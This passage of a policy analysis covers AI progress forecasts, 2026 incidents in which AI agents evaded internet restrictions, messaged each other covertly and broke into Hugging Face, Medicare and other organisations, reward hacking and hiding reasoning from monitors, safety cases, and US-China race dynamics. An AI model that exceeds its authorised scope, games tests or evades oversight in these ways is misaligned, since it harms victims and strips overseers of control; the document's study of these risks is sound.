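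Shared definitions would not remove the whole disagreement, because Kokotajlo and Naam look at much the same trends but differ over whether success on tasks with clear answers will carry over to messy ones.

### What should change an official's mind

Officials should worry most if AI starts to succeed at things it now does badly. Examples would be a model designing a test that METR's staff wanted to use, or a clear acceleration in the public records for efficient training. If OpenAI's agents completed 80% of half-day research tasks, instead of just under half, that would weaken Naam's main argument. It would also matter if other companies' models started to show the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, raising the figure for all developers from 1.4 towards 2. The most alarming finding would be that AI had made an important contribution to training a model without human help, because that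 would remove the reassurance in METR's November report.

Other results should lower the official's estimate, such as Anthropic's index returning to its old rate once the effect of its larger models has passed, OpenAI's success rates stalling for two or three updates, or computing becoming the limit that METR could not find. Continued failure on judgement tasks would also lower it, especially if the models kept improving at everything a computer can mark. A few months of slower progress would be much weaker evidence, because companies have been pausing training and holding back releases for safety reasons.

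Staff polls, lines of code and statements by executives deserve little weight in either direction. People inside a laboratory may be right, but they have said similar things with each new model, and outsiders cannot tell whether their impressions are accurate or the result of excitement.

The evidence most likely to settle the question is already in a report of about 100 pages that METR gave Anthropic. The public version lacks most of what METR found most informative. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz supports the idea because legislators could then read the full text without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

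## Whether present safety methods can control more capable systems

Even if progress is slower than the steepest projections, developers will keep building stronger models, and governments need to know whether today's safety methods will control them. Governments got far more evidence on this in 2026 than before, because AI agents broke into companies and a government website that nobody had told them to attack. These incidents are signs of three dangers that need different remedies, though ministers have tended to treat them as signs of one.

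A bank could face misuse of AI, an agent acting outside its instructions, or a lasting loss of control. If a criminal uses an AI agent to steal from the bank's customers, that is misuse, because the agent is doing what its user wants. If the bank's own agent, told to reduce late payments, breaks into a customer's accounts to find out why he hasn't paid, it is acting outside its instructions, but the bank can still switch it off, repair the damage and apologise. In a lasting loss of control, nobody could switch the agent off, perhaps because it had copied itself to computers the bank couldn't find. Police and better passwords help against criminals, and better training and monitoring help against an agent that exceeds its instructions. There may be no remedy after a lasting loss of control, so people would have to rely on precautions they had already taken.

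Narayan discussed these dangers together in a speech in west London. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that he cited the break-in at Australia's Medicare website, said Britain's defences would probably fail too, and then spoke about the "age of superintelligence" and machines that leave people in charge. He offered to look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A stronger bill could help hospitals keep out all kinds of intruders, but it would not make an AI agent more likely to follow its instructions.

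### The Hugging Face attack and what followed

In the best-documented incident, in July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, mainly one that it never intended to release. It had given them weaker safeguards than its customers' models have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around a restriction meant to keep them off the internet, left one another messages they were not meant to send, and broke into Hugging Face, largely to find ways to pass the test. About 700 agents attacked the company, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR findings reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

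The main intrusion began on 11 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face and went public on 21 July. OpenAI's account mentions no earlier notice to any government, so officials may have learned of the attack when everyone else did. OpenAI could have known much sooner, because one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. The managers who dealt with a related fault in early July didn't grasp what that meant. Testing resumed after repairs, and the agents were soon exchanging messages again.

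The attack is evidence of AI acting outside its instructions. Nobody had asked for it, so it was not misuse, and people stopped it, so the loss of control was not permanent. OpenAI nevertheless called it a "warning shot" and admitted that models were reaching a level that could allow real loss of control. It quarantined the model most responsible and, for two weeks, paused some training of models it planned to release. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

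Despite those measures, an agent in a training run again got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI paused work because its agents had gone beyond their instructions.

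Anthropic had similar failures on a smaller scale. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest break-in was in April, more than three months before the disclosure. One model planted software that ran on 15 systems. In these cases too, AI acted outside the limits its developer intended, though the test setup was partly to blame. A model that mistakes a real company for part of a test may attack it without being willing to cause real harm.

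### How Australia found out about Medicare

The break-in at Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, shows how slowly such news can reach a government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November. The dates below are Australian, and the break-in happened on 18 June in the United States.

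| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into a Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
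| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

OpenAI apparently did not know about the break-in either for the first 54 days. It found the incident only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search billions of past runs, so Australia was warned partly because of an attack on an unrelated victim in another country. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the break-in might never have come to light if the company had not emailed.

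The 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email are harder to excuse. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, but now considers partial information better than none. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said staff had seen the matter as technical, so they wrote to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Nobody at the agency read the message for about 36 hours.

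The Australian government then took nine days to tell its own prime minister's office. Staff first rated the impact as low, which was reasonable for a portal of health statistics from which no patient records are known to have leaked. But rating an incident by its damage can hide an important cause. An agent that got around a refusal would have interested the country's AI Safety Institute regardless of what data it took. The institute heard only after a ministerial aide suggested telling it, because the government would "get asked when they were advised". The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both agreed, so the agency, like the company, had reasons to keep quiet.

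OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. It now monitors models in training as they work, Kwon said, and it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, far better than 83 days. Governments still depend on the company whose agent did the damage to tell them about it, so Canberra is considering making such reports compulsory.

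### The attack on Britain's welfare department

Ministers learned of the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in the ordinary way. The department detected it on 26 November, took services offline as a precaution and soon confirmed that it was deliberate. Four days after detection, Prime Minister Burnham was discussing it in Parliament. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that he first told MPs the attack's speed and nature "does indicate" the use of AI tools, then said the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street kept to the weaker wording. Nobody named a suspect or the agency that had made the assessment, and *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cautions against treating the assessment as a finished forensic finding.

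On present evidence the attack was probably misuse, since Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, called it deliberate and malicious. But Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself, and Australia's experience shows that an AI agent can break into a system without its operators' knowledge. By 2 December the Department for Work and Pensions had found no evidence that it had lost customers' data, according to its *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, and key pension services were back online a week after the attack.

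The wider evidence on misuse is stronger than this one case. According to The Straits Times, Burnham said Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and had gained no ability that ordinary criminals lacked. AI had made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Familiar defences therefore still work, and organisations that promptly repair known flaws will block many of these attacks.

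### Signs that developers are gaining control

Developers can point to improved safeguards against misuse, at least in the best-defended models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that it was getting harder to trick models into ignoring their safeguards, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But AISI could still break every system it tested with a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on many kinds of request. It attributed most of the differences between companies to how much effort each had put into defence. This suggests that more money and staff would help against misuse, although the report found much less progress with open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

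OpenAI's evidence on agents that exceed their instructions comes from its investigation of the July attack. When it retested its models with the instructions and controls that customers' versions have, their tendency to break into other systems on that test fell by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Neither the controls nor the monitoring was running during the attack. By this account, the July failure came largely from not using tools the company already had, which can be fixed.

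These results probably overstate how well the safeguards work, because OpenAI already knew about the July attack when it improved its monitoring. Rare failures also add up over many runs. If the safeguards cut the failure rate from one run in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a billion runs would still produce 10,000 failures.

Another source of reassurance is the system card, in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, test results and risks. Some cards include an alignment rating based on how often the model deceives, cheats or helps with harmful requests across many staged situations. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it called the model its best aligned so far and suspected that it was the best aligned from any developer. Such ratings are useful for comparing models, but they cover typical behaviour in situations the developer thought of. The July attack arose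 in unusual circumstances, when agents spent enormous effort on tasks that looked impossible. A model can also do more harm than its predecessor despite a better rating, because people give it more access and it is more capable when it goes wrong.

Anthropic has also reported that Claude agents can do some alignment research themselves, with good results on a problem whose answers a computer can score. If this works more widely, safety research could speed up along with the rest of AI research, and safety methods would improve as models do. But METR found that models remain poor at research that calls for judgement, and it takes judgement to tell whether a new method will keep a much stronger model under control. People would also have to check safety advice from systems they don't yet know how to trust.

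### Signs that control is slipping

OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more frequent over a training run that contributed to the model involved in the July attack, and that training had rewarded the cheating. The main worry about current methods is that training rewards an agent for results, so the agent learns whatever produces them, including tricks its developers would forbid if they noticed. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, add that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This evidence is consistent with the AISI directors' judgement that current techniques have serious limits.

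Investigators could reconstruct the July attack largely because the agents wrote out their reasoning before acting. One agent wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Developers now rely heavily on other models that read this reasoning as it appears and raise an alarm, but the method is fragile. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI penalised a model for expressing an intention to cheat, and it kept cheating but stopped writing the intention down. A developer that trains a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning may therefore lose its best way of detecting misconduct. Later models may also reason less in words that people can read, even if no developer intends this.

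Pre-release tests are also becoming less reliable. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2026), found that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no model in the institute's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. On 21 July 2026, the institute reported cheating in every one of its evaluations of cyber capability. Both findings may have been correct for the models and tests concerned, but the earlier reassurance was soon out of date.

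OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence on both sides. The company had planned to release the model in October, but Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI found the fault and delayed the release, which is how a release check should work. But the model still exceeded its limits after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its safeguards and alignment training following the July attack. Withholding a model from the public also does not prevent an accident inside the laboratory, where both the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins began.

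### Do these incidents foretell a lasting loss of control?

Christiano argues that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course that an attempted AI takeover would. Agents began by cheating on a task, escaped the space assigned to them, recruited one another and ended with administrator-level control of a group of OpenAI's own computers. In his view, the only missing steps were treating people as obstacles and aiming for complete control. He expects much more capable systems, trained in much the same way, within a year or two. If companies develop AI as fast as they can, he puts the chance of a takeover at roughly even, though he admits that no model or comparable set of past events supports any such estimate.

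Parts of the attack fit his account. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gaining access and gathering information that might be useful to the group. One hesitated over an unauthorised step, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Access and allies are useful for almost any goal, so an agent might seek them without any ambition to rule. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the episode was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

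A reader who replied to her offered a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task, and hiding information or communicating with other agents was useful for that. OpenAI's figures lend this some support. Of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, 93% were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that none of its models had ever solved. The agents had no good way to give up. Many had found the answer they needed days earlier but kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the scoring program required more. They also got in each other's way, and some refused to take part or tried to stop the others. This looks more like the result of a badly designed test, which a developer could change, than a rebellion.

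The July break-in probably happened because an AI agent misunderstood a scoring rule, but a more capable agent could do much more damage through a similar mistake. If shutting an agent down would prevent it from finishing its task, avoiding shutdown helps it complete the task, so a lasting loss of control doesn't require an AI that wants power.

But the incidents can't show how likely that is, because nobody knows whether the agents would have resisted if OpenAI had tried harder to stop them. It is also unclear whether models would be able to resist. AISI found that models' success rate on tests of copying themselves across the internet had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, though it thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence that they had tried to spontaneously.

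Answers to the questions METR has proposed for independent inquiries into such incidents would help to settle this dispute. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should ask whether an agent actively deceived people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause. Christiano's forecast would lose much of its support if the cause were a few badly designed tasks, but it would be much stronger if similar behaviour returned after a developer had repaired them. The repeated escape in September slightly supports his forecast, but OpenAI was still introducing its repairs then.

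### What a convincing demonstration would contain

Engineers in dangerous industries already make safety cases before they use a system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a specific purpose and place. Britain began to require one from operators of offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to identify what could go wrong and explain why its precautions are enough, and the regulator can reject the argument.

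Suppose a laboratory wants a new model to rewrite the software that trains its successor. In its safety case, the laboratory would have to name the harms it is ruling out, such as the model secretly altering the tests its successor must pass. The laboratory could argue that the model lacks the skill to do this, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try. A good case would support more than one of these claims, so that a mistake about one would not leave the laboratory unprotected.

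Evidence that a model lacks the skill is the easiest to check, provided skilled testers work hard to get the best performance out of it. But this evidence goes out of date quickly, as the rise in self-copying scores shows. Safeguards need to be tested against a model that is trying to defeat them, which is a harder test than the ordinary behaviour reported in a system card. Testers could instruct a model to tamper with the software while the laboratory's monitoring tries to catch it. AISI already has a team that attacks companies' internal monitoring in a similar way.

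A safety case must also cover how people will respond to an alarm. If monitoring catches 99% of attempts and nobody reacts, an agent that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in evading it. If staff stop everything at the first alarm, the agent has a 99% chance of being stopped on its first attempt. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI missed warnings in May, which suggests that this rule matters as much as the quality of the monitoring.

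Evidence that a model would not try to misbehave is the hardest to obtain, partly because ruling out rare failures takes so many tests. If a model behaves well in n independent tests, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3/n runs. If OpenAI's agents affected 100 organisations in two billion runs, or one for every 20 million, testers would need about 60 million clean runs to rule out a failure that rare. This also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and evidence that models can tell the difference casts doubt on that. A laboratory would therefore need other kinds of evidence, such as an understanding of how training produces a model's goals, or methods of reading its internal workings that don't depend on what it writes.

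Three more requirements follow from the 2026 incidents. The case would have to cover training and internal tests as well as released products. Outsiders would need enough access to challenge it and the power to refuse approval. And the developer would have to predict how its next model would behave after each fix, so that others could compare the prediction with the result. A developer that had predicted the behavior of several models in a row correctly would deserve more trust than one that explained each failure afterwards.

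Even a company that met all these requirements would have shown only that one model was safe for a while. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international statement of research priorities, still lists the control of highly capable systems among the subjects that need work. Superintelligence would make the problem harder because a developer could no longer argue that the system lacked the skill to cause harm, and would struggle to show that safeguards designed by people could contain it. The argument for safety would rest almost entirely on the claim that the system would not try to cause harm, which is the claim for which developers now have the weakest evidence.

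## Whether restraint by one country would hand the lead to another

If developers cannot yet show that a much more capable system would be safe, they could wait until they can. The Trump administration objects that China would not wait. In September, Trump refused to slow American AI and claimed a lead over China of a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in November, he said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

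Critics answer that a superintelligence nobody could control would endanger the country that built it as much as any other, so both governments have reason to agree on limits. Both arguments can be right. Two countries may each prefer that neither race, yet race anyway because neither trusts the other to stop. Whether they can avoid that depends on what China is trying to build, how far behind it is, and whether each side could detect the other's violations of an agreement.

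### How Beijing describes the subject

Chinese leaders mostly talk about AI as something to use. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, that AI development should be oriented towards applications. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan aims for smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Its numerical targets all concern adoption, with none for AGI or superintelligence.

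Such documents support the conclusion that the Chinese government has not made superintelligence its official goal, but not the stronger conclusion, drawn by some Western analysts, that China is not racing to build it. The Politburo asked officials to pay attention to general AI in April 2023, and in September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described AGI as a step on the way to superintelligence. A Chinese company could reach superintelligence while the state focused on putting agents into factories, much as American companies got ahead of their own government.

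Chinese documents discuss loss of control more explicitly than either of Trump's 2026 executive orders on AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI safety framework whose list of future risks included systems that acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and try to take power from people. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

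These are statements of principle, and they set no level of capability at which a Chinese laboratory would have to stop. They are also hard to reconcile with China's enthusiasm for open-weight models. Once a company has released a model's parameters, neither it nor Beijing can withdraw the copies, so neither can guarantee that people keep control of them. Xi nevertheless urged countries in July to adopt open-source AI, and he later proposed an open-source community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices".

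In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, alongside a plan that gave the United Nations a central role in AI governance. The plan dealt more with sharing the benefits of AI with poorer countries than with inspecting laboratories. That emphasis suits a country whose companies release many of their models for free. An organisation that limited frontier training would also suit China while it is behind, because the limits would bind the leader first. This is one reason American officials distrust such proposals even when they agree with the wording.

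### The talks with two names

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Trump, the subject returned in trade negotiations, where the two sides held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two presidents made the dialogue permanent and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

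The American and Chinese governments have described the results differently ever since. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording for September from a White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese wording.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
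|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both presidents agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| The Shenzhen meeting | "Joint guardrails", and people involved in major military decisions | More communication on safety risks, and AI under human control |

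The Foreign Ministry's phrase about wording, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, is a polite way of not agreeing. Xinhua still wrote "artificial intelligence" in November. The difference in terms could matter for more than pride, because the American definition is very broad and both sides need to know which incidents a channel for "SI incidents" covers.

There is little public information about the exchange due in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who leads on relations with China, said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met for about an hour, with trade, Iran and Taiwan also on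 the agenda. Xinhua's account includes Xi's remark on human control but does not mention a session of the dialogue.

Trump announced the "joint guardrails" at the White House the next day and said of the technology that the "problem is, it may be too super". Nobody said what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If a conversation between the presidents counts as the promised exchange, as The Korea Times had read the September fact sheet, it took place on time. If the exchange was to be specialists comparing how they test models, neither government seems to have reported one by early December. Neither has said that the incident channel is working.

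The most specific result came from Bessent, who told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that both presidents wanted people involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he said more narrowly that "no major military operation" should start without a person. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports both versions. A ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles in seconds might break the first version but comply with the second. China's published account contains neither, so the agreement so far rests on an American report of a conversation. In 2024 China also declined to endorse a declaration on military AI that about 60 countries supported in Seoul.

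Holding the AI talks inside the trade negotiations helps because Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, already meet regularly, but it also exposes the talks to disputes about other things. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two countries' trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI talks could stop too.

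### How large the lead is

Trump's figure of a year or more is longer than most estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and AISI puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so these figures are a rough guide to China's position. In January 2026, Epoch compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

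A lag of a few months can mean a large difference between models. If time horizons double every four months, a laboratory four months behind has models with half the leader's horizon, and one seven months behind has models with about 30% of it. The published measurements also leave out models that American laboratories keep in-house, so the real gap could be wider. Chinese companies may be holding models back too, but they have usually released them quickly.

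A lead of four months leaves little room for a unilateral pause. One 90-day waiting period of the kind Amodei proposes would use up about three-quarters of it if Chinese laboratories kept their pace. They might slow down, though. Laboratories that follow can copy published methods, train on the outputs of the leader's models and see which expensive ideas worked, but if the leader stopped, they would have to find the next step themselves. Nobody has a good estimate of how much that would slow them, and it is probably the most important unknown in the argument over slowing down alone.

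The American lead also depends on chips. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making them. Chinese models can still be only months behind, because developers have used chips bought earlier, rented others abroad and found ways to train with less. American rules on chip sales have also changed direction more than once. The administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November and that Lau and colleagues describe.

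None of those chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The number approved still helps show how much the controls matter. If every approved chip were as fast as an H200 and ran at the efficiency large clusters usually reach, together they would perform almost 9 × 10²⁶ operations in a month, nearly twice the estimated total for training Grok 4. But about two dozen companies would have shared the chips, so no single developer could have used them all.

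The United States tightened its controls in November. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule on remote access, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and the Commerce Department blacklisted seven Southeast Asian companies. One was Megaspeed, a data-centre operator accused of helping restricted chips reach China. House leaders of both parties want further limits in the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

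Trump says he wants to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, but he concedes that China will then make its own. Bessent reports few Chinese orders for the H200 for that reason. People who want the United States to slow down still have some grounds to support export controls on chips, because a longer lead makes waiting less risky. But the controls should worry those who want an agreement with Beijing, because China regards them as an attempt to hold it back and might not accept a limit on training from the same government.

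### A race between two states

A simple calculation shows what an agreement would have to achieve. Suppose two states each choose whether to hold back or race to build superintelligence. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to state A and the second is its value to state B. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative size matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
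| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is the simplest form of the administration's argument.

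Now suppose the two states agree to hold back and can inspect each other. If one cheats, the other catches it with probability p, and then both race. The cheat gets 4 if it escapes detection and 1 if it does not, so on average it gets

4(1 − p) + 1p = 4 − 3p

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, while cheating is worth an average of 4 − 3p, where p is the chance of being caught. A country therefore does at least as well by holding back when 4 − 3p ≤ 3, or p ≥ 1/3, so inspectors would need to catch only one cheat in three.

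A government that expects superintelligence to decide who runs the world will value winning alone at much more than 4. If it values winning alone at 10, cheating brings 10 − 9p on average, where p is the chance of being caught, and p must be at least 7/9, or about 78%, for restraint to be as good a choice. If it values winning alone at 100, p must be at least about 98%. A leader who believes that "whoever wins SI wins" puts this value very high, and so needs almost perfect inspection before he can trust another country.

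The critics' argument about shared danger lowers the value of winning alone. Suppose that winning is worth 10 if the winner keeps control of what it has built, and −10 if it does not. With a 35% chance of losing control, the average value of winning is 10 × 0.65 − 10 × 0.35 = 3, the same as holding back. Above 35%, neither state would want to cheat even if it would not be caught. Below 35%, the danger still reduces how much detection an agreement needs, because it makes winning less valuable. So Washington and its critics disagree less about how rivals behave than about how likely the winner is to lose control. AISI's directors do not know that likelihood either, and they have no evidence that current methods will be adequate.

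Even very good inspection is not enough to bring about an agreement. If A is sure that B will cheat, A gets 1 by racing at once. If it holds back, it gets 1 only if it catches B, and 0 otherwise. Racing is therefore still A's best reply, however good the inspectors are. Each side also needs some reason to believe that the other intends to comply. This is the best argument for modest steps such as an incident channel, which let a government show good faith at little risk.

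The model leaves out late detection, false alarms and the gap between the two states. A state that cheats for months before anyone notices keeps its head start. If that raises its payoff when caught from 1 to 2, the required detection rate rises from 1/3 to 1/2, or from 7/9 to 7/8 where winning is worth 10. If inspectors' false alarms destroy one in ten agreements that both sides are keeping, the required rate in the first example rises from 1/3 to 2/5. The leader can also wait longer than its rival, which may not want to freeze the gap.

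Above all, the model treats governments as the players, but companies build the AI. An American president could sign an agreement that an American laboratory broke, perhaps without knowing it, as OpenAI did not know for weeks that its agent had entered Medicare's portal. But the model also leaves out some facts that make cooperation easier. Real governments decide again every few months, so each can hold back a little, watch the other and adjust, rather than stake everything on one choice.

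### What inspectors could check

The probability p depends mostly on hardware. Companies need large numbers of advanced chips, few firms can make them, and sellers know who first bought them. Nvidia has begun to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. The Megaspeed case suggests that a register of chips would be incomplete, but smuggling a few hundred thousand chips is much harder than smuggling a few thousand.

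Large data centres are hard to hide because of the electricity and cooling they need. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts, the 10,000 chips that would do 10²⁵ operations in about a month need 14 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial site could use without attracting attention. Doing 10²⁷ operations in a month would take a million such chips and 1.4 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Satellite images would show the construction, and engineers would notice the load on the grid. A state could spread the work over ten months with 100,000 chips, but it would then have to conceal a 140-megawatt site for most of a year.

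A government can know that a data centre exists without knowing whether it is training new models or answering customers' questions, since the same chips do both. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so inspectors could compare these with the developer's account of the run. The method would need tamper-resistant chips and a government willing to admit the inspectors, and existing Chinese chips were not designed for it. But it would let inspectors confirm the size of a declared run without learning everything about the model.

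Inspectors could not detect the spread of a better training method, because researchers can carry the idea in their heads. Small runs and the tuning of finished models use too little power for inspectors to notice. Inspectors also could not easily tell whether a laboratory's AI agents were answering customers or designing the next model, the activity that most worries AISI. A limit on recursive self-improvement would therefore be harder to verify than a limit on the size of training runs, though it may matter more. Because training methods keep improving, an agreement based on counting chips would need lower limits every year.

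For most purposes, inspection could probably meet the one-in-three standard for very large training runs, and it might meet the 78% standard for the largest if both countries admitted inspectors. It would fall far short of either standard for research on methods. The public accounts of the September and November meetings do not mention inspection.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposes a way to restrain a race without relying on trust or inspectors. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Meta's Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because a successful attempt would leave it at the rival's mercy and a failed one might produce a system that nobody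 controls. Knowing this, each state would refrain from an open bid for dominance.

In the 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state trying to dominate AI alone would face sabotage by its rivals. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already roughly describes the position of the great powers. Sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyber-attacks that corrupt a training run, then escalate to attacks on power plants or cooling, and finally to missile strikes on data centres. To keep this deterrence stable, they want governments to make clear in advance what they would attack and in what order, and to build data centres far from cities. They also want states to keep chips and model weights from terrorists and to make more chips at home.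 They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which they think China would try to wreck or match. That puts them at odds with the US-China commission, although they share its fear of falling behind.

The proposal has the same structure as the calculation above, with spies in place of inspectors and sabotage in place of the race that follows detection. Deterrence depends on the chance that a rival notices the project in time and stops it. If the rival would notice 90% of the time and stop 80% of the projects it noticed, the combined chance is 72%, just short of the 78% needed when winning alone is worth 10.

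Critics doubt that the chance would be so high. Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons soon after the paper appeared. Satellites can detect a missile launch and both sides know roughly what a warhead would do, but a laboratory's progress towards superintelligence is largely invisible, and nobody knows at what point it becomes decisive. A developer can also keep copies of its model in several places and spread its computing between sites, so an attack might set it back by weeks rather than years.

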